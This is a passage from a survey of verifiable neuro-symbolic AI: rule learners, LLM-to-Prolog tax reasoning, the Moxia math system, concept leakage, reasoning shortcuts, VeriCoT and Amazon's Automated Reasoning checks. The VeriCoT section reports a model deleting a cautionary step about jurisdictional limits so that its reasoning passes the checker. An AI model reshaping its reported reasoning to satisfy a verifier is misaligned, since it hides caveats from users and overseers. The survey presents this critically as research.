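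All of these accuracies come from forcing FERL to name one class in every case, so they are not selective accuracies. The paper also reports a "set coverage" of 0.92, the share of cases in which the true label is among the labels FERL keeps. A system that always kept every label would score 1. FERL narrowed the answer to a single label in 74% of cases. In a dataset with two classes, the rest are abstentions, but in one with eleven, keeping two labels is still informative.

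How often FERL abstains also depends on how it combines evidence. A tree contains short rules nested inside longer ones, so its rules share conditions. When the researchers combined all the rules as if they were independent, ignorance almost vanished. FERL then gave a single label in 99.9% of cases, but it was less accurate. In the large version, they therefore combined only the leaves. The "ignorance" in the table reflects such choices as well as the data.

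### Language models as transcribers

Tax law already consists of rules, so a program doesn't need to learn them, but it does need the rules and the facts of each case in a formal language. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used language models to translate both into Prolog, a programming language for facts and rules, which then did the calculation. They tested this on 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset that Holzenberger and Van Durme had helped to create. It includes nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

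The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both the statutes and the case into Prolog. In the third, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the case, with five similar translated cases as examples. The system gave no answer if the Prolog program failed to produce a proper result or ran for more than ten seconds.

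| Model | Who does what | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model calculates | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates statutes and case | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | People translate statutes, model translates case | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Model calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model translates statutes and case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | People translate statutes, model translates case | 81 | 13 | 6 |

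These OpenAI models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the pattern of errors matters more here than the totals. Prolog applies rules correctly, so a wrong answer usually means that it received the wrong facts or rules. The withheld cases mostly come from failures in the generated code rather than gaps in tax law. If the code runs but misstates someone's marital status, the answer is not withheld.

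Putting a case into a fixed format also seems to be a different skill from calculating the tax. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, got 74 cases right by calculating the tax directly, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, got 22. When the models instead put the cases into the fixed format, using human-translated statutes, R1 got 40 right and V3 got 78. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may lead a model to carry out steps it should leave to Prolog.

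The researchers also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed. When the statutes had been translated by humans, requiring two separate GPT-4.1 translations to agree produced 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the model sometimes arrived at the same wrong amount twice. Requiring a translation to agree with a direct calculation eliminated the errors but left 53 of the 100 cases unanswered.

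### Moxia and the MATH problems

*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a mathematics system in which the language model does even less. One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The system uses a text pattern to identify the type of problem and select a template, which contains a prompt for the model and a program for solving problems of that type. The model transcribes two numbers, n = 7 and k = 3. The program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people. This leaves four gaps between them, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three named people in different gaps, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144.

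The program keeps a list of its steps, and a formatter turns the list into prose. The formatter has no access to the problem and contains no language model, so it can't add a plausible-sounding step that the program didn't take. About three quarters of the templates don't use a language model.

Moxia withholds its answer if no pattern matches, if the model reports that it can't transcribe the problem, or if the program can't derive a result. Bruno describes an early bug in which the program answered when it should have withheld. Asked for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a die, the model transcribed the question correctly, but the program did not recognise the condition "greater than 4". Because of an unintended default rule, it counted zero matching outcomes and answered 0 instead of 1/3. The program now has a list of conditions it can handle and withholds the answer for any other.

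On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a 2021 collection of school competition problems, Moxia got 4,780 right and none wrong, and withheld 220 answers. In 109 of the withheld cases, the model declined to transcribe the problem or the system rejected its transcription. The solving program rejected another 80.

But Bruno built the templates from the test problems as well as the training problems, so this result does not measure performance on unseen problems. There are 5,741 templates, more than the number of test problems. Earlier versions of the paper treated a subset of 500 problems as unseen, but Bruno has withdrawn that claim. The result does show that one can write programs for nearly all of a fixed collection of problems, and that a small language model can supply the inputs to those programs without causing any wrong answers.

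Results on other collections are much weaker. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Moxia answered 1,100 of 1,319 and got 929 right, a selective accuracy of 84.5%. On GSM-HARD it answered 921 of 1,319 and got 630 right, or 68.4%. Few of the specific templates fit these problems, so most of the problems go to two general templates, which require the model to turn a story into equations. If the model assigns a number to the wrong person, the program correctly solves the wrong equations and shows every step.

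Even on MATH, the derivation is not always part of the computation. Ten of the 4,780 correct answers had no derivation. Three came from a fallback program that has no template. The other seven had a template, but its explanation code didn't cover the case, so that code must be at least partly separate from the code that finds the answer. A strict requirement to justify every answer would have withheld all ten.

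Bruno also has Moxia export theorems for Lean to check. These cover 3,142 of the correct answers. Lean now accepts them all, but seven failed to compile on the first attempt. Two of the seven were false, although the answers were correct. One had lost the leading coefficient of an expression, and the other used a vector from the wrong place in the problem. Tests on stock examples had missed all seven failures, and Bruno found them only by compiling the theorem for every answer that Moxia had given. Bruno repaired five and had the system export no theorem for the other two. Even when Lean accepts a theorem, it has not checked whether the model transcribed the problem correctly.

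### Long lists, manual work and misleading patterns

Short rule lists are easy to read but often less accurate. FERL's smallest version has about six rules and averages 77.8% on the 30 datasets, while the version that reaches 83.2% has about 143, each with up to twelve conditions. In the same comparison, the trees learned by C4.5, a standard program, averaged 254 leaves. An applicant could still follow the few FERL rules that match their own case, but an auditor who wants to know how the lender would treat everyone else has to consider all 143 rules and how they overlap.

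Hand-written rules require labour instead. While preparing an earlier version of the paper, Bruno added three templates, which together let Moxia answer about 17 more problems. Thirteen general templates, for operations such as "solve" and "simplify", produce 35% of Moxia's correct answers on the easiest MATH problems but only 5% on the hardest. The rest come from templates for particular types of problem, so Bruno calls the system "a catalogue more than an engine". Legal rules also take a lot of work to write. ABDA-NL's version of *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American lawsuit over who owned a baseball, needs 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. But a tax statute applies to millions of people, so translating it once could be well worth the effort. Jurayj and colleagues point to projects that have begun doing this for French tax law and Canadian policy proposals.

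Learned rules avoid most of this work, but they can reproduce patterns in the records that are dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The data showed this pattern because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

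A requirement for derivations would not have stopped this, because an asthmatic patient's low score would have come with a valid derivation that accurately described the computation. Being able to read the rule helped, because doctors could see that it was absurd. The researchers concluded that the neural networks in the project must have learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, but not what else the networks might have learned, so they chose a more readable model for patients, although the networks were more accurate.

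This safeguard works only when readers can recognize that a rule is false. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it again associated asthma with lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not tell from the model whether this was true without finding out how the hospitals had treated those patients.

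## Rules applied to concepts learned by a neural network

The rules so far test facts that already have names, such as age, income or asthma. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is instead a list of about 150,000 brightness values. A program could learn rules over them, for example "if value 81,204 exceeds 0.61 and value 3,377 is below 0.2, predict magpie". A checker could verify a derivation from that rule, but a reader would learn nothing from it, because a single brightness value means nothing by itself. Rules about which word appears at which position in a letter have the same problem.

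People can't write useful rules at this level either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The traffic rule is simple, but nobody can specify by hand which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian.

### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* splits the task in two. A neural network g takes the input x and gives a score to each concept on a list of named concepts. A second stage f then computes the label from those scores alone:

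ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ), and therefore ŷ = f(g(x)).

In a standard collection of bird photographs, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the labels are 200 species. The second stage can be a small network, a rule learner like those in the previous section, or rules that people wrote.

Suppose the second stage has a rule that a black-and-white bird is an oystercatcher if its beak is red and a magpie otherwise. For a dim photograph, the network gives "has a red beak" a score of 0.3, so the system answers "magpie". A birdwatcher who can see the red beak changes the score to 1, and the answer becomes "oystercatcher". Researchers call this change an intervention. It lets a person with no knowledge of neural networks correct the system, as long as the second stage uses the concept the way its name suggests.

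Whether it does depends partly on training. In *independent* training, g learns from images with concept labels, f learns from the true concepts, and neither affects the other. In *joint* training, they learn together by minimising

λL_c + L_y,

where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y is the error on the label, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary neural network with names attached to one of its layers.

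### Leakage through graded scores

A score between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or a no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model uses this extra capacity to pass on other information about the label. Its simplest task has two concepts, c1 and c2, and the label y = c1 OR c2. Suppose joint training produced the following scores for c1 (the numbers are invented).

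| True c1 | True c2 | Label y | Score for c1 | Score rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

When the scores are rounded, the network gets c1 right every time. But the second stage can now ignore c2 and answer 1 whenever the score for c1 exceeds 0.2. This rule always gives the right answer, but in the second row it answers 1 because of a c1 score of 0.40, which a reader would take to mean "c1 is absent". If a person corrects that score to its true value of 0, the answer changes to 0, which is wrong.

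*Hard* concepts, which pass only 0 or 1 to the second stage, prevent this. The first two rows then have the same c1 value, so the second stage has to use c2 to tell them apart. Parisini and colleagues call a model hard if its two stages are also trained independently, which rules out leakage by construction. On the OR task, their hard model's scores for c1 were mostly close to the true values of 0 and 1. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with c2 and the label. With λ = 0.01, they followed the label more closely than they followed c1.

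Models gain most from leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. Joint training can push information about the spread into the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who then corrects that score also changes what the second stage infers about the spread. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) recounts a more extreme case from an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". It did much better than chance even when the training images contained no 3s or 4s, so both concepts were always false.

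To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a concept's score reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals. They use *mutual information*, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With H(y) as the uncertainty about the label, the leakage for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

In the OR example, if the four rows are equally common, knowing the true value of c1 removes about 38% of the uncertainty about y. The leaky score removes all of it, and the difference, about 0.62, is the score's leakage. A companion measure calculates the same difference for what each concept's score reveals about the other concepts.

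Accuracy scores do not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues chose three pairs of models with almost equal scores. In one pair, the models got 99.3% and 99.5% of concepts right, and 99.0% and 99.1% of labels. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, but the other fell 30 percentage points short. In the other two pairs, the leakier models fell 14 and 67 points short. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the leakage measure and this shortfall ranged from 0.49, for images of skin lesions, to 0.84, for synthetic pictures of shapes.

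Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 could make the model worse at predicting the label. Testing how a model responds to interventions, which are corrections to its concepts, can also fail to reveal leakage. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, and their training includes random corrections. Such a model can respond well to corrections and still leak more than a model that responds badly.

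### Reasoning shortcuts

Hard concepts block extra information, but a concept can still have the wrong meaning. This can easily happen in *neuro-symbolic predictors*, in which people supply the rules and a network learns the concepts those rules mention. Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually train these systems on the final labels alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system predicts labels accurately from concepts with "unintended semantics".

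In the driving example, the rule is that the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability of "stop" is then

1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

If the network confuses the two concepts and gives 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian", the result is still 0.92. Training compares only this number with the correct action, so it can't favour the right version over the confused one, however many images the developers collect. The confused system stops for a pedestrian and explains that the light is red. Marconato and colleagues point out that if someone reused its concepts in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are people in the road.

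A network can also satisfy a rule without using it. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" whether or not it stops. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut and describes it as a particular danger when the rules provide most of the training signal.

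### A digit-addition example

Suppose a system must add two handwritten digits shown in pictures. One network reads each digit separately, and a fixed rule adds the readings. The training set has two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network could learn to read 4s as 5s, 5s as 4s, 2s as 3s and 3s as 2s.

| Pictures | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Sum |
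|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| 5 and 3 (not in training) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | differs |

The swapped system gets both training sums right and always follows the rules of addition. It gives wrong answers only on new combinations, such as 5 and 3.

There are many other ways to misread these digits. The readings of 4 and 5 only have to add up to 9, which ten pairs of digits do, and the readings of 3 and 2 have to add up to 5, which six pairs do. That gives 60 possible readings, only one of which is right. More information rules out some of them, though not always as many as one might expect.

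| What the training data fix | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and no two digits may have the same reading | 36 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| Sums, products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, and the true values of one 4 and one 3 | 1 |
| The two sums, plus the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

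The row without repeated readings corresponds to a common remedy, requiring the network to be able to redraw each picture from its concepts. This stops it from reading a 4 and a 2 as the same digit but does not prevent swaps. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on sums and products together and write that only the intended reading then remains. But swaps remain too, because the order of two digits changes neither their sum nor their product (4 × 5 and 5 × 4 are both 20). A second task helps with a swap only if the order of the digits matters to it, as it does when comparing them.

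### When the ambiguity goes away

The two extra sums in the last row work because 5 + 5 = 10 leaves only one possible reading for a 5. The other sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2 in turn. When the training examples cover every pair of digits and one network reads both pictures, digit addition has no shortcuts, because each double, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, has a different sum.

Other rules stay ambiguous even with complete data. Suppose a network is given pictures of two binary digits, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets the label right for all four combinations. If the network processes both pictures together instead of separately, there are 15 wrong ways to classify the digits that always give the right label. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels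 alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

Designers can look for this problem before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues describe one program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows and another that tests whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. An extra rule can sometimes break the symmetry. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would help if the training images include enough green lights with pedestrians. For addition, any extra rule that helped would change what addition means.

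Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. Two labels are enough in the digit example because the network reads each picture separately, so what it learns about one 4 applies to other 4s. A network that looks at a whole street scene could learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. The full version of the driving dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about two million combinations.

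*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling work by having the network compare each new input with a few labelled examples of every concept. If the concepts form clearly separate groups, one example of each should remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. In the results Marconato and colleagues collected, both full labelling and this method removed all shortcuts on digit sums and on two tasks with simple shapes, but neither removed them all on the driving task.

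### Withholding when the concepts are uncertain

A system can also avoid using concepts that it predicts with low confidence. Lockhart and colleagues add a switch to a concept bottleneck model whose network also predicts the label directly. If the highest concept probability is above 0.75, the second stage computes the label from the concepts. Otherwise the system uses the direct prediction and gives no explanation. A system that must justify each answer would have to withhold that prediction.

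The switch also checks only the highest probability. This suits the datasets Lockhart and colleagues used, where each image shows one thing, such as a digit or an item of clothing. In a street scene, a red light at 0.95 would turn on the explanation even if the probability of a pedestrian were 0.5. A stricter version would check the probability of every concept the derivation uses.

A bigger problem is that a network that has learned a shortcut is usually confident in it. The swapped digit reader may be 99% sure that a 4 is a 5, because nothing in its training contradicted this. Two recent methods try to make such a system's confidence reflect the ambiguity. One, called bears, trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for learning different concepts. Suppose half of them read a 4 and a 5 correctly and the other half swap them. They all give 9 as the sum, but their combined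 prediction for each digit is split evenly between 4 and 5. The system would therefore withhold this answer if it required high confidence in each digit, but not if it required high confidence only in the sum.

The system has to keep each network's readings together for this to work. If it stored only "4 or 5, equally likely" for each picture, it would also give two 4s and two 5s a 25% chance each, so half of its probability would go to the wrong sums, 8 and 10. The other method, NeSyDM, avoids this problem with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step and so can represent how they depend on each other.

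Marconato and colleagues report that bears, with only five to ten networks, recognised ambiguous concepts better than the alternatives in its tests, and that NeSyDM matched or improved on it. Neither method removes a shortcut, but both can show people which concepts most need labels. Both also work only if they find the competing meanings. If every network in the group learns the same swap, their outputs will agree and look reliable.

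### Rules written by language models

These systems also need someone to write the rules in logical form. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write them. For each of 18 tasks, including digit sums, driving and small sudokus, a model received an English description and a list of variables with their meanings, and wrote a formula. A program then compared the formula with an expert's by counting the combinations of values that each one allows.

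The researchers illustrate their method with the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Its three variables have eight combinations, and the rule forbids only the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move forward. Suppose a model instead writes that the car moves forward if and only if the light is green and the road is clear. This version allows four combinations, all among the seven that the original rule allows. Its precision is 4/4 and its recall is 4/7, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.73. But the stricter rule is arguably better, since the original lets the car drive through a red light. The score measures agreement with the reference rule, which may itself be a poor one.

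Given detailed descriptions that listed each rule, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 of 0.786 over several prompts and output formats, and 7.8% of its formulas had syntax errors. Across all the models, the average F1 was 0.455 with detailed descriptions and 0.330 with less detailed ones, so the results depend heavily on how precisely a person has already stated the rules. The study tested only open-weight models, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

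Bortolotti and colleagues then built formulas from three models into predictors that give zero probability to any output the formula forbids. In its best configuration, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these allowed exactly the same combinations as the expert's. The two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks. When a formula was usable, the predictor's F1 on test cases was on average within 0.03 of its F1 with the expert's formula. The largest drop in F1 was 0.11, with a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations. F1 also dropped by 0.08 or 0.09 for some predictors whose formulas were equivalent to the expert's, so the content of the rules can't have caused those drops.

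The study also reports perfect consistency for the usable formulas, meaning that every test prediction obeyed the expert's formula. However, a prediction can obey all the rules and still be wrong. On one set of road scenes, the predictor scored an F1 of only 0.31 even with the expert's own formula. The researchers also supplied the names and meanings of the variables, so they did not test whether the network's concepts matched those names. Bortolotti and colleagues show that a language model can often write a correct rule about red lights, but the rule would not protect against a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

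### Why the checker accepts both failures

Suppose the lender wants to approve more people like B and adds a fourth rule that approves any applicant who has steady work and an income of at least 30,000. A network uses the applicant's bank statements to classify whether they have steady work. Nobody has labelled old statements for steady work, so the network learns the concept from records of which borrowers repaid. B earns 34,000 and the network classifies B as having steady work, so the system approves the loan with a short, valid derivation.

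But B is a freelancer with long gaps between jobs. The network may have learned a reasoning shortcut, reporting steady work for anyone who pays the rent on time because that also predicts repayment. Or the rule may accept any steady-work score above 0.2, and B's score may be 0.4 because of leakage, meaning that the network has mixed in information about B's savings. The checker accepts the derivation in both cases because it takes "steady work" or the score of 0.4 as given, just as it took A's income. Requiring a justification therefore does not cause the system to withhold the answer.

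Requiring hard concepts would block the second route, and the lender can enforce that requirement without reading any bank statements. Detecting the first route requires someone to read a sample of statements and compare them with the network's outputs, which means producing some of the concept labels the lender had hoped to do without. B could also spot the mistake in the approval letter, but has little reason to complain about it.

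## Translating a language model's reasoning into logic and checking it

A language model could also assess B's application directly by reading the lender's rules and B's bank statements, then writing out its reasoning in English and giving an answer. A logic program can't check reasoning written in English, and that reasoning may depend on unstated facts. To give the answer a derivation, a system has to translate the reasoning into formulas and find any missing premises. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does both.

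### Checking one step at a time

VeriCoT uses a language model to translate written reasoning into formulas, one step at a time. If a step needs a term that the vocabulary lacks, the model can add it and try again. After repeated failures, the system marks the step *untranslatable*.

Next, the system checks the new formula against the earlier ones using Z3, a solver that searches for a situation in which every formula in a given set is true. If no situation makes both the earlier formulas and the new one true, the step is a *contradiction*. If no situation makes the earlier formulas true and the new one false, the new formula follows from them and the system accepts the step.

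Often neither is the case, because the step relies on an unstated premise. A language model then looks for premises in the question, the source documents and common sense, and translates them into logic too. The system drops any premise that conflicts with the earlier formulas and uses Z3 to check whether the step follows from the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*. In an optional last stage, a language model judges whether the documents support the premises attributed to them and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable.

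Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a document that grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
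| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | |

To check the second step, Z3 looks for a situation in which the added premise holds, Charlie was born in 2005, and Charlie is over 18 in 2023. It finds none, because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The last step follows from the other three, so the answer passes.

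If the model had written "at most 15" instead, the step would be ungrounded. Feng and colleagues write that the added premise would contradict it, but the premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, so he could still be 15. To find a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, for example that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

The method did find a real contradiction that a reader could easily have missed. In an answer about connexin hemichannels (channels in cell membranes), the model wrote that they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and then that they let through large therapeutic molecules. The system had added the premise that these large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so the two statements could not both be true.

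### How many correct answers fail the check

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three datasets. ProofWriter consists of puzzles about small invented worlds, such as one where the tiger visits the mouse if anything eats the tiger. BioASQ contains biomedical questions and supplies research abstracts with them. SARA is the tax-law dataset from the Prolog experiments. The counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages and the number of test questions. A strict gate releases only the answers that pass.

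| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Answers that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Accuracy of answers that pass | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers before the gate | 303 | 277 | 294 |
| Correct answers a strict gate discards | 133 | 204 | 245 |
| Accuracy of answers that fail | 61% | 80% | 79% |

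Rejecting every answer that fails the check would discard 44% of the correct answers on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and 83% on SARA. On ProofWriter, passing is a strong predictor of a correct answer, as Feng and colleagues say. On BioASQ and SARA, the answers that fail are almost as accurate as the model's answers overall. Only about 86 answers passed on BioASQ and 56 on SARA, so the passing answers' small advantage on those datasets could be due to chance.

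ProofWriter suits the method because its texts already consist of facts and rules. Tax questions and medical abstracts leave more unstated, and an answer fails if any step fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models would probably translate better and make fewer unsupported claims, so these pass rates are weak evidence of what the method could achieve now.

### Premises chosen to fit the step

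The premise search takes a step the model has already asserted and looks for statements that would imply it. Without this search, the pass rates fall to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, so nearly every derivation that passes contains premises the system added to make its steps follow.

Suppose the model writes that B can afford the loan. The search might add "anyone who earns 34,000 can afford a small loan" as a common-sense premise. Nothing on file conflicts with this premise, and the step follows once it is added. Z3 cannot distinguish it from the premise about Charlie's age, so only the judge or a human reader can reject it.

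The judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source texts as supported by them. It accepted 93% of the common-sense premises on BioASQ but only 84% on SARA, and it rated about a fifth of these premises as unnecessary. But the judge is also a language model, and it may make the same errors as the model that proposed the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee correct premises.

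Still, having the premises in writing lets a loan officer object to the sentence about earning 34,000.

### Revising the reasoning until it passes

Feng and colleagues also showed the model why its reasoning had failed and asked for a revision. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy across all answers barely changed (74.1%, 82.0% and 81.4%), which suggests the revisions mainly changed the arguments rather than the answers.

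Some of these changes are clear improvements. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model wrote that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another, although the text also has a rabbit that eats a dog. The model then rephrased the step without this claim, which the answer did not depend on.

Another revision is more worrying because it removed a possible limitation that a tax adviser would want to know about. The question was whether a section of tax law applied to Alice, an American employer who had hired Bob for farm work. One step in the model's reasoning was that there might be "jurisdictional implications" and that the text it had been given did not cover geographical limits. The system could not translate "might" into its logic, so the step failed. The model deleted the step, and the answer passed. The conclusion didn't depend on the deleted step.

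### Checking answers against a company's policy

A company can avoid searching for premises after the fact by setting its rules before anyone asks a question. Amazon sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A language model translates a policy document into formal rules, which people can then inspect, test and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into facts and a conclusion. If a solver finds that the translations differ in meaning, the service by default reports the text as ambiguous. Otherwise the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the facts.

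An and colleagues give the example of a park with these prices:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee in credits. A credit is worth a dollar and costs 60 cents, and credits come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

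A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. Without credits, the fee is 0.6 × $37.50 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents more than the senior has. With credits, the fee rises to 0.75 × $37.50 + $10 = $38.125, but the senior can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. The total with tax is $35.34, so the senior can get in. The solver finds that the chatbot's "no" does not follow from the policy, and gives one case in which that answer is right and one in which it is wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" valid.

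In a larger test, the service judged answers to questions about 59 documents. It judged each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them about valid answers. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated rules.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that are right | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 99.4% |
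| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| Language model as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report the share of valid answers approved. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Amazon's Byron Cook says that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". A customer might take this to mean that 99% of approved answers are right, or that the service can confirm 99% of right answers. In this test, 94.4% of approved answers were valid, and the service approved only 14.9% of valid answers.

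The table does not show a large advantage over simply asking a language model. But when a model could keep revising its answers, the service's formal check approved far fewer wrong ones than methods that relied on a language model's judgement. The researchers let a model rewrite rejected answers up to ten times, using each method's feedback. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as impossible to answer from the documents. After the revisions, the service had approved an answer to one of these, while the four methods that relied on a language model's judgement had approved answers to between 9 and 14.

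Correcting the rules by hand also helps. In a 62-item test on an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. One problem was that the automatic translation had turned a rule and its exception into two conflicting rules, like R1 and R3 in C's case. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, and only later makes an exception for people whom the airline refused to board.

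Even with good rules, an approval covers only what the rules mention. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The service might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so a company that wants to withhold unapproved answers has to build that step itself.

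### When the formula has a different meaning

Charlie's derivation contains a small translation error. The last step is about 2023, but its formula, "Qualifies(charlie)", has no year. The same formula would mean that Charlie still qualifies in 2030, at 24 or 25. The omission is harmless for this question but could produce a wrong answer to another.

Small models make such errors often. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small model to translate FOLIO, a set of English logic problems, and its first attempt matched the reference formula 44.1% of the time. To produce the training data, they asked a larger model for ten translations of each text and grouped those with the same meaning. A translation from the largest group was right more often than one chosen at random. Amazon's service also uses agreement between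 translations, but as in the tax experiments, several translations can contain the same mistake.

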